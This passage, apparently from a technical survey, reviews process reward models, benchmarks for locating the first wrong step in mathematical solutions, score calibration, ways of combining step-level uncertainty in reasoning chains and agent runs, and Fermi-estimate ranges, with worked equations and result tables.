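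The paper tested this on mathematics problems with images, using 16 rollouts per prefix for training. With four base models, the two-number judge was better than an ordinary one at choosing among 16 solutions, by 1.3 to 3.4 percentage points on average. The method also uses the reliability estimate to save computation. It generates solutions in batches and stops when the best candidate's pessimistic score is higher than every other candidate's optimistic score. Otherwise it returns to a doubtful step and samples new continuations from there. This used 17% to 34% fewer tokens than always generating 16 solutions and was slightly more accurate on all four benchmarks.

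The judge found wrong steps about as well as the ordinary judge, scoring between 0.6 points lower and 1.2 points higher. This is not surprising, because the second number measures how reliable the forecast of success is, not whether the step is correct.

### Training without step labels

Gadetsky and colleagues train a process reward model without step labels or known final answers. They insert a plus sign after each step they provisionally treat as correct and a minus sign after the first one they treat as wrong. They then use an ordinary language model to compute how probable these signs are. For the clinic solution, they compare a minus after step 2 with the alternatives, such as a minus after step 3 or no minus at all.

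The researchers scored several solutions together, so the earlier marked solutions served as examples for the later ones. They then trained the process reward model to choose error positions to which the language model assigned high probability. They had to correct for one failure, in which the language model gave high scores whenever every solution was marked with an error at the same position, regardless of where the real errors were.

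On the benchmark that Zheng and colleagues built, the trained judge was up to 15 percentage points more accurate at locating first errors than the same language model was when it scored each solution separately. But the judge's training signal comes entirely from that language model, so if the model always marks the leap-year mistake as correct, the judge will probably learn to do the same.

*The Weakest Link Tells It All* takes an intermediate approach, learning step scores from the correctness of final answers alone. Human or other direct step labels still seem to be worth having. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), a new method beat an ordinary supervised judge from the same training set-up by 9.2%, but the best overall result came from a Qwen judge with additional large-scale step labels. A judge that learned from automatically inferred labels did very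 badly.

### Finding the first wrong step

ProcessBench (Zheng and colleagues) contains 3,400 solutions by 12 open models. A judge has to name the first wrong step or report that there is none. Three mathematicians with doctoral-level expertise labeled each solution, and a fourth and fifth did so if the first three disagreed. If no three agreed, the researchers dropped the solution. They discarded about 30% of the solutions in all, so the benchmark leaves out many of the most disputable cases.

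The main score is the harmonic mean of two accuracies, one on solutions with an error and one on solutions without:

F1 = 2 × (accuracy with errors × accuracy without errors) ÷ (accuracy with errors + accuracy without errors)

A judge that accepts every solution gets an F1 of 0, no matter how many of the solutions are correct. On Omni-MATH, Llama-3.3-70B accepted 90.5% of the correct solutions but found the error in only 28.2% of the incorrect ones, for an F1 of 43.0.

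The table compares trained judges with critics, which are general language models prompted to check the solution. A critic writes an analysis before giving a verdict. Some process reward models now do this too, including the one Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) built in *GPRM*.

| Judge | Type | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd, 7B | Trained on rollouts | 47.9 | 29.5 | 24.8 | 23.8 | 31.5 |
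| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | Trained on human labels | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 |
| GPRM, 14B | Trained to write an analysis | 74.7 | 79.3 | 73.9 | 75.3 | 75.8 |
| GPT-4o | Critic | 79.2 | 63.6 | 51.4 | 53.5 | 61.9 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Critic, reasoning model | 88.0 | 78.7 | 57.8 | 61.3 | 71.5 |
| o1-mini | Critic, reasoning model | 93.2 | 88.9 | 87.2 | 82.4 | 87.9 |

The first two judges started from different language models, so the gap between them doesn't measure the value of human labels alone. The general reasoning model in the last row, o1-mini from 2024, had no special training on step labels for this test, but it did much better than a specialised judge from November 2026. Being able to work through the mathematics seems to help more than specialised training does, although o1-mini may also be a much larger model.

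A judge also does better when it is given the steps that follow the one it is judging. GPRM checks whether a step is valid in itself, agrees with earlier steps, helps solve the problem and makes sense given the later steps. Its input also includes its own verdicts on the earlier steps. In an analysis by Zhang and colleagues, a judge without the later steps located the first error correctly in 49.2% of cases and chose the wrong step in 37.6%. Adding the later steps cut wrong choices to 15.7%, largely because the judge stopped treating exploratory detours as errors. However, the judge needs a finished solution, so scoring a step while a model is still writing requires generating the rest first.

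The judges' scores differ much more on harder problems. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) collected 200 solutions to recent olympiad-level problems from GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Experts spent over 500 hours marking the 1,860 steps, and counted a step as wrong if it was insufficiently justified or relied on an earlier mistake. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored 78.3 at finding the first error on ProcessBench but 37.3 on Hard2Verify, and Llama-3.3-70B fell from 58.0 to 2.5. GPT-5 scored 69.7 on Hard2Verify.

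The weaker judges failed mostly by approving nearly every step. Increasing gpt-oss-120B's reasoning effort from low to high raised its score on individual steps from 61.5 to 74.6. Taking a majority vote among several quick judgments by the smaller gpt-oss-20B barely helped. GPT-5's score for finding the first error rose from 69.7 to 75.7 when the prompt asked for a verdict on every step instead of the number of the first wrong step.

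More recent models still often misidentify where errors occur in proofs. In *FaithSieve*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had experts mark 350 olympiad-style proofs and 200 university-level proofs by GPT-4o. The table shows how often each model correctly judged whether a proof contained an error, and how often it also correctly located the first error.

| Judge | Olympiad, right verdict | Olympiad, right verdict and position | University, right verdict | University, right verdict and position |
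|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88.3% | 72.3% | 87.0% | 75.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.9% | 70.9% | 77.5% | 70.0% |
| Opus 4.6 | 89.1% | 71.7% | 77.0% | 64.5% |
| GPT-5.4 with formal checks | 93.7% | 81.4% | 92.5% | 84.5% |

In 16% of the olympiad proofs, GPT-5.4 correctly labelled the proof as flawed but marked the wrong step. The last row shows a method that splits the proof into small inferences, translates suspicious ones into the formal language Lean, and has a computer program check them. When the researchers removed the splitting and kept the rest, the share of olympiad proofs with the right verdict and error position dropped to 60.9%, below that of GPT-5.4 alone.

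Strong critics can also be too strict. In *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting accepted 112 invalid proofs and rejected 95 valid ones, nearly always because it penalised them too heavily. The smaller Intern-S2-Preview-35B rejected only 17 valid proofs but accepted 251 invalid ones.

### Calibrating the scores

A judge that only chooses the best of several solutions doesn't need calibrated scores, because halving every score wouldn't change their order. Calibration matters when a developer relies on the score itself, for example to decide how much more computation to use.

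Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Know What You Don't Know*, tested whether process reward models' scores match the probability of reaching a correct answer from a given prefix. They ran rollouts from many prefixes with six reasoning models and compared the success rates with the scores from Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a leading small judge at the time. The judge's scores were too high, especially for weak models and for the AIME competition problems. For R1-Qwen-7B's AIME solutions, the average calibration error was about 0.5.

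This doesn't necessarily mean the judge misjudged the steps. Its training labels came partly from assessments of whether steps were correct, and a weak model can write a correct first step on a problem it will almost certainly fail. That step deserves a high score, even though the score greatly overestimates the model's chance of solving the problem. The judge also has no information about which model will continue the solution.

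To correct the scores, Park and colleagues collected rollouts on 500 training problems and replaced the judge's final layer. The new layer predicts several quantiles of the success rate, such as the 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles. The true rate should lie below the 10% quantile in only one case in ten, so this quantile serves as a cautious estimate. For a quantile β, a prediction r and an observed success rate p, the training loss is

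loss = β × max(0, p − r) + (1 − β) × max(0, r − p)

Suppose the observed rate is 0.75 and β is 0.1. The loss is 0.9 × 0.15 = 0.135 for a prediction of 0.90 and 0.1 × 0.15 = 0.015 for a prediction of 0.60. Overestimates are penalized nine times as much as underestimates of the same size, so the loss favors cautious, lower predictions. The table shows the calibration error before and after the correction, using the 50% quantile.

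| Model that wrote the solutions | MATH500, before | MATH500, after | AIME, before | AIME, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.279 | 0.094 | 0.236 | 0.004 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.098 | 0.086 | 0.355 | 0.098 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 0.110 | 0.086 | 0.508 | 0.069 |

The smallest calibration error in the table, for Llama-3.2-1B on AIME, is also the least impressive. The model solved only 0.4% of its attempts, so a judge could get an error close to zero by predicting failure every time.

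With a calibrated score, a developer can work out how many attempts a problem needs. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the number required for a chance C of at least one correct answer is

N = log(1 − C) ÷ log(1 − p), rounded up

To have at least a 99% chance of getting a correct answer, a developer needs two attempts if the success rate is 0.95, four if it is 0.75, and eleven if it is 0.35. If a judge estimates the rate at 0.95 when it is really 0.35, the developer will make two attempts and have only a 58% chance of getting a correct answer.

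Park and colleagues allowed up to 64 attempts per problem and used the judge to pick the best one. With the judge's original scores, the formula almost always set the number of attempts to one. With the 10% quantile from the corrected judge, Qwen-2.5-7B reached 83.7% accuracy on MATH500 using 23% of the full budget, compared with 85.4% for 64 attempts every time and 79.9% for a single attempt. On AIME, the corrected judge saved little because its scores led to using between 91% and 100% of the full budget.

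### A judge that chooses among options

In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (November 2026) reported better step scores from what they call a decision model. Their company, FuturixAI, built it by adding a new output layer to a Qwen model with about 27 billion parameters. The model takes a question with a list of options and gives each option a probability without writing any text. To judge a step, it receives the problem and the solution up to that point and answers whether the step is correct. It can also read the whole solution and divide the probability among "no error", "step 1", "step 2" and so on.

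Agnihotri and Kapoor ask each question with the options in both orders and average the results, since language models tend to favour certain positions in a list. They then correct the probabilities with a formula that has only two adjustable numbers, a and b:

corrected probability = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(a × log(p ÷ (1 − p)) + b))

In the correction they fitted for final answers, a was 1.036 and b was −0.556, which turns a raw probability of 0.75 into 0.64. For steps, they fitted the correction on 100 labelled ProcessBench solutions and tested it on others. The ordinary judge in the table is the same Qwen model without the new output layer.

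| Judge | Labelled solutions | AUROC | Brier score | Calibration error | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary judge, 27B | 100 | 0.940 | 0.058 | 0.015 | 68.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 100 | 0.954 | 0.051 | 0.012 | 72.2 |
| Decision model | 0 | 0.972 | 0.051 | 0.073 | 77.0 |
| Decision model | 100 | 0.972 | 0.041 | 0.011 | 77.2 |

The drop in calibration error from 0.073 to 0.011 shows that a judge may need little labelled data on familiar kinds of problem. The other two judges reach almost the same error with the same labels, so the decision model has no clear advantage there. Its better AUROC is a more meaningful advantage. But the decision model is almost four times as large as the process reward model in the comparison, and the 72-billion-parameter version of that reward model has a slightly higher published F1, at 78.3. The AUROC also pools steps from different problems,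 so some of it may come from recognising hard problems.

Another test checked whether the flagged steps caused failures. Agnihotri and Kapoor took 800 wrong solutions by Qwen3-1.7B and had the model retry from just before and just after the flagged step. It succeeded in 13.3% of attempts from before the step and 6.9% from after it. For a randomly chosen step, the two rates were 9.1% and 9.7%. Flagged steps therefore tended to reduce the chance of recovery, and this evidence doesn't depend on human labels.

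Calibration was worse on hard problems. On problems that the small model mostly failed, the decision model gave the answers an average probability of 0.28 of being correct, but only 17% were. This result is for final answers rather than individual steps, and the correction was based on answers of mixed difficulty. A developer who wants calibrated step scores on hard problems will probably need labels from hard problems.

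### Whose uncertainty the score measures

A judge that reads only the text of a step can't tell whether the model that wrote it was unsure. Suppose two models both write "1900 is divisible by 4, so February had 29 days". The first would write 28 days in half of its attempts, and the second would write 29 every time. The judge gives both lines the same score, even though only the first model was unsure. A middling score can also reflect the judge's own ignorance of the calendar.

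The correction by Park and colleagues ties the judge's scores a little more closely to the reasoning model by using that model's own success rates. The judge can learn, for example, that Llama-3.2-1B usually fails on a certain kind of problem. But it is still predicting the model's success from the outside, as a teacher estimates how a pupil will do.

When a model checks its own solution in a second pass, the judge at least has the same knowledge as the reasoner. Pandit and colleagues had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 check their own olympiad solutions. Gemini accepted 92.9% of its own correct steps and 85.1% of GPT-5's, so it was more inclined to approve its own work. It also caught a smaller share of its own errors than of the other models' errors. But GPT-5 also had the most trouble with Gemini's errors, so part of the reason may be that those errors were harder to spot.

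For each solution, Pandit and colleagues also compared the share of steps that a model got right with the share that it later judged correctly. The second share was usually higher, and they infer that checking tends to be easier than solving. This is a weak test, because the two shares would be equal for a judge that approved every step. Still, a model whose second share is higher has flagged more incorrect steps than correct ones.

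A model that reports its confidence while it reasons has more information than either kind of judge, because it also has its activations from writing each step. Even so, the confidence reports on individual steps that Theron and Mavi and colleagues collected were mostly little better than chance.

### Outside mathematics, and where the judge lacks the knowledge

Most process reward models are trained on mathematics problems, which have definite answers and let researchers check rollouts automatically. Tests in other fields are starting to appear. *LSR-Ben* (2026), for example, measures how well judges find the first error in solutions from nine areas of logic and science.

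Zhang and colleagues tried GPRM on records of AI agents that did household tasks in a text-based world, shopped online and answered research questions. Without any training on such tasks, the 14-billion-parameter version found the earliest mistake in 54% of failed runs. GPT-4.1 found it in 28% when asked directly, and in 45% as part of a system designed for debugging agents. Some of what GPRM learned from mathematics therefore carries over to these tasks.

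The decision model's high confidence was most misleading on graduate-level science and code. When it gave a final answer a probability above 0.9, the answer was right in only 76% of cases on science and 74% on code, compared with 87% to 94% on mathematics, general knowledge and instruction-following. Agnihotri and Kapoor attribute this to missing knowledge, since the judge reads a program without running it and can miss an unusual input that makes the program fail. Using 100 labels from coding tasks reduced the calibration error on code from 0.142 to 0.090. Such labels can lower the judge's overall confidence on code to a suitable level, but they don't help it identify which programs are broken.

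People have the same difficulty. The experts who labelled ProcessBench hesitated when they weren't sure how to solve a problem, so Zheng and colleagues gave them reference solutions. Even then, the first three experts agreed on fewer than half of the faulty Omni-MATH solutions.

Formal checking is a partial remedy, but only if the formal statement matches what the solution claims. Wang and colleagues score each Lean translation for faithfulness and discard the unfaithful ones. When they relaxed this filter, the share of olympiad proofs with the right verdict and position fell from 81.4% to 70.9%, slightly below GPT-5.4 without any formal checks. Lean also doesn't check whether the assumptions in a translation are true. If the translation assumes that every year divisible by 4 is a leap year, Lean will confirm that February 1900 had 29 days.

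## How uncertainty in the parts becomes uncertainty in the answer

Even with a confidence score for every step, a reader has to combine the scores to judge how far to trust the answer. The right way to combine them depends on what they mean.

### Chains in which every step must be right

Suppose a solution has five steps, the model is 95% sure of each, and the answer is right only if all five are. If each 95% is conditional on the earlier steps being right, the chance that all five are right is 0.95⁵, or about 0.77. Multiplying is correct even if the steps depend on one another, because each 95% already takes the earlier steps into account.

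If each 95% is instead the chance that the step is right whatever happened before, the answer depends on whether the errors coincide. Each step is wrong in 5% of cases. If they are the same 5% for every step, all five steps are right 95% of the time. If no two errors ever coincide, 25% of solutions contain one and only 75% are free of errors. *Generalized Logical Operations among Conditional Events* (2018) proves the limits for any number of steps n:

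p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ − (n − 1) ≤ P(all right) ≤ the smallest p

The lower limit is 0 if the sum on the left is negative. If each of 20 steps has a 95% chance of being right, the chance that all are right can be anywhere from 0% to 95%.

For two steps, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, give the exact value in terms of the correlation ρ between the outcomes of the steps:

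P(both right) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

In one example, a single coin toss decides whether each of two steps is right, so each is right half the time. If heads makes both right and tails makes both wrong, the chance that both are right is 0.5. If heads makes only the first right and tails only the second, that chance is 0. A confidence of 0.5 in each step is perfectly calibrated in both cases, but multiplying the two confidences gives 0.25, which is wrong both times.

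Steps of reasoning are rarely independent. As *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) points out, an uncertain early decision can become the premise of later ones. In the clinic problem with boxes of 90, suppose the model is 60% sure of the leap-year step and 99% sure of each other step, given the ones before it. The product is 0.58. If the model had instead reported the chance that each line is true, the figures for the last three lines would have included the doubt about February, at about 0.59, 0.58 and 0.58. Multiplying those by the first two figures gives 0.12, which counts the same doubt four times. A prompt that asks for step confidences therefore has to specify whether each one should assume that the earlier steps are correct.

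### The product and the minimum

A common alternative is to take the lowest step confidence as the confidence in the whole solution. For five steps at 0.95 each, this gives 0.95, the highest value those figures allow. If each figure is the chance that its step is true, the minimum is right when the other steps are wrong only in cases where the weakest step is wrong too, as in the clinic example, where the lowest figure is 0.58. If each figure is conditional on the earlier steps being right, the minimum is right only when every other step is certain.

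The product of the step confidences can also be too low. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) notes that a single low-confidence step can sharply lower the score of a whole run. A long run can score low even when every step has high confidence, since 100 steps at 99% give a product of 0.37.

Neither the product nor the minimum suits scores that predict, from the steps so far, how likely the solution is to succeed. If that probability stays at 0.75 through all five steps, the solution has a 75% chance of ending correctly, but the product is 0.24. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) therefore recommends using only the last step's score when a judge has learned from rollouts. In its tests of choosing the best of eight solutions, the last score worked better than the product or the minimum for such judges, but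 worse for judges trained on human or model verdicts about each step.

How the step scores are combined often matters little for picking a solution. Gadetsky and colleagues compared using the last score with using the product of the scores on solutions from four models, and average accuracy differed by at most one percentage point. But these tests don't show whether a combined score is a sound probability.

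### When a wrong step leaves the answer right

Both rules also treat every mistake as fatal. If the model can correct a mistake later, or the mistake makes no difference, the chance of a right answer is higher:

P(right answer) = P(no wrong step) + P(some wrong step) × P(right answer despite it)

Five conditional confidences of 95% multiply to about 0.77. If 40% of flawed solutions still end correctly, the estimated probability of a correct answer is 0.77 + 0.23 × 0.40 = 0.86. In the clinic problem with boxes of 100, a confidence of 60% in the leap-year step would lower both the product and the minimum of the step confidences to 0.6 or less, even though the doubt doesn't affect the answer.

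One way to avoid combining confidence across steps is to estimate, at each step, the chance that the whole task will succeed. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) defines confidence this way for agents, which are models that carry out tasks by taking actions, because a long task has many valid routes, so it is often unclear what would count as a "correct" single action. This estimate needs no further calculation, but it doesn't show which step is doubtful.

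Lin and colleagues compared the product of per-step success rates with the share of error-free runs in ALFWorld, a simulated household where an agent had 50 steps to finish a task. They counted a step as right if it didn't lengthen the route to the goal, according to an expert planner. For Qwen3.5-9B, multiplying the actual success rates of the first 20 steps predicted that 49.0% of runs would be error-free up to that point, but 62.2% were. At 50 steps, the prediction was 13.9% and the actual share was 27.4%. The predictions were too low because errors clustered in certain runs. Some clustering remained among repeated attempts at the same game, so differences in difficulty between games don't fully explain it.

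After its first wrong step, the agent got the remaining route back to its earlier length in about 60% of cases. But it finished the task in only 10% of them, because it had used up too many of its 50 steps.

The agent also stated its confidence in each action and in the whole task. The running product of the action confidences predicted success with an AUROC of 0.732, compared with 0.533 for the whole-task confidence. But a baseline that used only the number of steps taken reached 0.755. Failing runs tend to last longer, and the product shrinks with every step, so it may have predicted success largely because it tracked the number of steps.

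### SAUP and UProp

Two methods try to account for the way doubt carries over from one step to the next. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *SAUP*, give each of an agent's N steps an uncertainty U, computed from token probabilities, and a weight W for how much the step matters. They combine them as a weighted root mean square:

total = √(((W₁U₁)² + … + (WₙUₙ)²) ÷ N)

The weight depends on how far the run has drifted from the question and how poorly the information the agent received fits the action it took. A statistical model trained on human-labelled runs uses these two distances to classify the agent as on course, somewhat off course or far off course.

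The researchers tested this on questions that agents answered using Wikipedia or a web search. The table gives the AUROC for telling right final answers from wrong ones.

| Questions and model | Best method without combining steps | All steps, equal weights | SAUP |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Llama 3 70B | 0.669 | 0.728 | 0.755 |
| HotpotQA, GPT-4o | 0.772 | 0.782 | 0.778 |
| MMLU, Llama 3 70B | 0.605 | 0.615 | 0.638 |
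| MMLU, GPT-4o | 0.610 | 0.612 | 0.626 |
| StrategyQA, Llama 3 70B | 0.610 | 0.629 | 0.783 |
| StrategyQA, GPT-4o | 0.710 | 0.723 | 0.809 |

The learned weights helped a great deal on StrategyQA, whose yes-or-no questions need several unstated inferences, but much less elsewhere. For GPT-4o on HotpotQA, simply giving later steps more weight did better than the learned weights (0.797). Learning the weights also requires labels. *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (2026) had none for its own recordings of agents, so it left out the learned weights when it adapted the method.

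With equal weights, SAUP (Situation Awareness Uncertainty Propagation) gives ten equally uncertain steps the same score as one such step, so it doesn't add up risk across steps. The score can rank runs, but it isn't a probability of failure.

*UProp* (Duan, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2025) splits a step's uncertainty into its own and what it inherits from earlier decisions. Suppose the clinic model would write 29 days in step 2 in 60% of attempts and 28 in the rest. Once step 2 is fixed, the sum in step 3 is certain, so its entropy is 0. Across all attempts, step 3 gives 91 days 60% of the time and 90 days 40% of the time, for an entropy of 0.67, all of it inherited from step 2.

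Computing the inherited part exactly would mean exploring every possible sequence of decisions, so Duan and colleagues estimate it. They sample ten runs, with ten alternatives at each step, and measure how much the text of the alternatives at earlier steps differs from the text of the decision the agent took. Comparing text takes little compute, but it could miss disagreements that matter in a calculation, because "February had 28 days" and "February had 29 days" are almost identical as text.

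Across five models, the measure that includes uncertainty inherited from earlier decisions had an average AUROC of 0.771 on tasks in a Linux operating system, compared with 0.748 for the best of seven methods that averaged the uncertainty of single steps. On StrategyQA, the figures were 0.628 and 0.593. Leaving out the inherited uncertainty lowered the AUROC on the Linux tasks by 4 to 7 percentage points. Inherited uncertainty also made up most of the total at later steps, partly because the definition adds a term for every earlier decision.

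Both papers tested whether their methods predicted a wrong final answer, but not whether they could find the step responsible. The survey by Lin and colleagues describes a third approach that aims to find that step. It represents an agent's planning, checking and writing stages as a Bayesian network, a diagram of which stages affect which, and computes the probability that each stage is at fault.

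### Multiplying uncertain quantities

Many questions call for an estimate rather than a chain of true-or-false steps. Suppose someone asks how many doses all the clinics in a region gave out in 1900. A model might estimate the number of clinics, the days each was open and the doses each gave out per day, with a 90% range for each estimate, and then multiply the three. A range of "a factor of 3 either way" runs from a third of the best estimate to three times it.

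| Component | Best estimate | 90% range | Factor either way | Log of factor | Squared | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinics | 110 | 100 to 121 | 1.1 | 0.095 | 0.009 | 1% |
| Days open | 240 | 160 to 360 | 1.5 | 0.405 | 0.164 | 12% |
| Doses per day | 12 | 4 to 36 | 3 | 1.099 | 1.207 | 87% |
| Total doses | 316,800 | 98,000 to 1,026,000 | 3.24 | 1.175 | 1.380 | 100% |

The calculation assumes lognormal errors, which means that the logarithm of each component follows a bell curve. Taking (natural) logarithms turns the multiplication into an addition. For independent errors in a sum, the standard rule, which Piano (2026), in *An Introduction to Measurement Uncertainty*, sets out for engineers, is to square the uncertainties, add them and take the square root:

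√(0.095² + 0.405² + 1.099²) = 1.175, and e^1.175 = 3.24

The total is only slightly more uncertain than its most uncertain component, because independent errors partly cancel and squaring them makes the largest one dominate.

If the errors are fully correlated, all three components are too high together or too low together. The logs then add to 1.599, and the range grows to a factor of 4.95 either way, or 64,000 to about 1.57 million. Anyone who multiplies the three low ends and then the three high ends gets this wider range, perhaps without realising that it assumes full correlation. A common source could produce nearly full correlation, such as a report that exaggerated everything about the clinics. With a correlation of 0.5 between each pair of errors, the factor is 4.1. If doses per day were overestimated exactly when the other two were underestimated, the errors would partly offset each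 other and the factor would be only 3 ÷ (1.1 × 1.5) = 1.8.

### Simulation for less simple formulas

The shortcut with logarithms fails once a formula also adds, rounds or branches. Piano describes the usual alternative, Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws a random value for each component from its distribution, calculates the formula's result, and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 90% of the results gives the 90% range.

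A simulation can handle uncertain facts as well as uncertain quantities. In the original clinic problem with boxes of 90, February could have 29 days in 60% of the draws and 28 in the rest. The answer would then be 13 boxes in 60% of the draws and 12 in 40%, which is more useful than an average of 12.6. With boxes of 100, the answer would be 11 boxes in every draw.

The simulation can also represent dependence between components if the model can identify its source. For example, an epidemic in 1900 would have raised both the days open and the doses per day. The simulation can first draw whether there was an epidemic, then draw both components to match. Drawing them separately would make the total look more certain than it is. When nobody can justify a particular form of dependence, *Probability Bound Analysis for Dependence Uncertainty in Risk and Decision Models* (2026) keeps each component's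 distribution fixed and computes bounds that hold for every possible dependence between them. These bounds are similar to the limits of 0.75 and 0.95 for the five steps.

### When the parts are overconfident

All these calculations take the component ranges at face value. Suppose the model's 90% ranges in fact contain the true value only 63% of the time. On a bell curve, the middle 90% extends 1.645 standard deviations either way and the middle 63% only 0.897. Every range is therefore too narrow on the log scale by a factor of 1.645 ÷ 0.897 = 1.83, and so is the total:

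1.175 × 1.83 = 2.16, and e^2.16 = 8.6

The 90% range for the total should be a factor of about 8.6 either way, from 37,000 to 2.7 million doses. The stated range, a factor of 3.2 either way, would look careful because the components were combined correctly, but it would contain the true value only 63% of the time.

The same problem affects chains of steps. If a model gives each of five steps a conditional confidence of 95%, but such steps are right only 85% of the time, the chance that all five are right is 0.44, not 0.77. Lin and colleagues saw this effect when they had a model answer unrelated questions in groups of four and multiplied its confidences. The calibration error was between 0.16 and 0.20 for single answers and between 0.36 and 0.53 for whole groups. In the one condition where errors were measurably correlated, overconfidence changed the product by 0.468, while the correlation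 changed it by only 0.048. For short chains, at least, fixing the individual confidences seems more urgent than modeling their dependence.

### Which component to investigate

In the estimate of total doses, the least certain component, doses per day, contributes the most uncertainty to the total. Narrowing its range from a factor of 3 to a factor of 1.5 would narrow the total's range from a factor of 3.24 to 1.8. Learning the exact number of clinics would narrow the total's range only to 3.23. Piano recommends the same reasoning for instruments. In an example where calibration contributes 68% of the variance and the fineness of the scale contributes 2%, buying a finer scale would waste money.

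But the least certain component can barely affect the answer. Suppose the clinics also received between 100 and 10,000 donated doses, with a best estimate of 1,000. That is proportionally by far the widest range, yet even 10,000 donated doses would add only about 3% to a total of 316,800.

A reader usually wants the estimate in order to decide something, so the value of checking a step depends on the decision as well as on the step's share of the variance. The value of information is how much better a decision would turn out, on average, if the reader knew the answer to a question before deciding. Suppose a clinic is ordering its medicine for January to March 2100, again at 12 doses a day and 90 to a box, and a model is 60% sure that 2100 is a leap year. If it is, the clinic needs 13 boxes; otherwise it needs 12. An unneeded box costs £50 and running short costs £200. The expected loss is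 0.4 × £50 = £20 from ordering 13 boxes and 0.6 × £200 = £120 from ordering 12. The clinic should therefore order 13, and checking the calendar first is worth up to £20. If the boxes held 100 doses, the clinic would need 11 either way, so checking would be worth nothing even though the model would be just as unsure about the leap year.

The time needed to resolve an uncertainty matters too. Looking up a leap year takes seconds, whereas finding a better figure for doses per day in 1900 might take weeks in an archive. For agents, Lin and colleagues compare the expected result of stepping in with that of letting the agent continue. Two runs can have the same chance of failure and still call for different responses, because an agent can close a file it opened by mistake but can't take back an email it sent to the wrong person.

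## Tests on estimates broken into components

Fermi estimation means working out an unfamiliar quantity from smaller ones that are easier to guess. For example, a model could estimate the total doses given out in a region by multiplying the number of clinics, the days each was open and the doses each gave per day. It could also give a range for each of these numbers, and a researcher could check those ranges against the facts. Most studies have tested only the total, to see whether splitting the problem makes the answer more accurate or whether the model's range for the answer is wide enough.

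### When splitting a problem helps people

Splitting a problem into components can make an estimate much better or much worse. In *Judgmental Decomposition*, MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) gave ten problems to 280 people, who estimated each quantity either directly or by estimating components whose product is that quantity. The researchers measured error as a ratio, so an estimate ten times too high and one ten times too low both score 10. The table shows the average error for seven of the problems. All seven are about the United States except the one on the wheat harvest.

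| Quantity | True value | Error, direct estimate | Error, from components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bushels of wheat grown in the world per year | 4.2 billion | 45.7 | 6.9 |
| Car accidents per year | 24.1 million | 93.3 | 1.9 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 16.9 million | 7.8 | 11.0 |
| Area in square miles | 3.5 million | 33.9 | 1.7 |
| Bank failures in 1993 | 4,004 | 10.5 | 19.5 |
| Immigrants from Argentina per year | 2,800 | 4.9 | 46.8 |
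| Presidents | 41 | 1.2 | 1.4 |

Splitting the estimate into components improved estimates for five of the six quantities in the millions or billions, but made them worse for three of the four smaller ones. MacGregor and Armstrong describe the gain on the large quantities as roughly 20-fold, but they got this figure by subtracting one error ratio from the other. Dividing the ratios gives a median improvement of about fourfold.

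They attribute this to people having little feel for very large numbers, which splitting lets them avoid. Splitting works only if the components are easier to estimate than the total and their errors aren't all in the same direction. *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation* also stresses the danger of errors in the same direction when estimates are multiplied. The question about Argentine immigrants met neither condition. People disagreed about each component as much as they did about the total. One component was the US population, which the researchers had assumed everyone would know, but the median estimate was wrong by a factor of about two.

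People were overconfident whether they estimated a total directly or split it into components. Those who estimated directly expected 38.9% of their answers to be within 10% of the truth, and 10.9% were. Those who used components expected 32.6%, and 9.0% were. Splitting reduced overconfidence slightly, but only because people became less confident. MacGregor and Armstrong didn't ask how sure people were of each component, and later thought they should have asked how difficult each one was. Henrion and colleagues had asked about difficulty in 1993, and their participants rated the components as easier than the total.

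### Models' ranges for Fermi estimates

A model should give a wider range when asked for a higher level of confidence. To test this, *LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) introduces FermiEval, a benchmark with 500 test questions from the Science Olympiad, a competition for school students. One question is how many pennies it would take to cover Pennsylvania. The answer key gives only the nearest power of ten, here 10¹³, and the model has to state the lowest and highest powers of ten it considers plausible at a given level of confidence.

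The main tests used GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and a version of Grok, all small commercial models. When asked for ranges that would contain the true answer 99% of the time, the models gave ranges that contained it about 65% of the time on average. This share, called coverage, hardly changed with the confidence level requested, as the table shows for GPT-4o-mini.

| Confidence requested | Coverage of the model's stated ranges | Coverage of ranges built from token probabilities |
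|---|---|---|
| 90% | 63% | 85% |
| 95% | 59% | 89% |
| 99% | 64% | 90% |

For the last column, the researchers asked the model for a single power of ten and recorded the probability of each number it might have written. They added numbers to the range, starting with the most likely, until the total probability reached the requested level. The token probabilities evidently reflected uncertainty that was missing from the model's stated ranges.

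Epstein and colleagues suggest that a model behaves as if it had access to only part of the range of possible answers each time it is asked. If that part holds 65% of the probability, even a 99% range can't cover much more than that. This "perception tunnel" hypothesis fits the flat coverage, but the researchers didn't test it directly. It implies that the accessible part shifts between attempts, so enough repeated ranges would together reveal the missing extremes.

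### Widening the ranges to fit past errors

Split conformal adjustment corrects a model's ranges without changing the model. It uses a set of questions with known answers to find out how much wider the ranges need to be:

1. Ask the model for a range for each of the n questions.
2. Score each range by how far the answer lies outside it. If the range runs from L to U and the answer is y, the score is s = max(L − y, y − U). The score is zero or negative when the range contains the answer.
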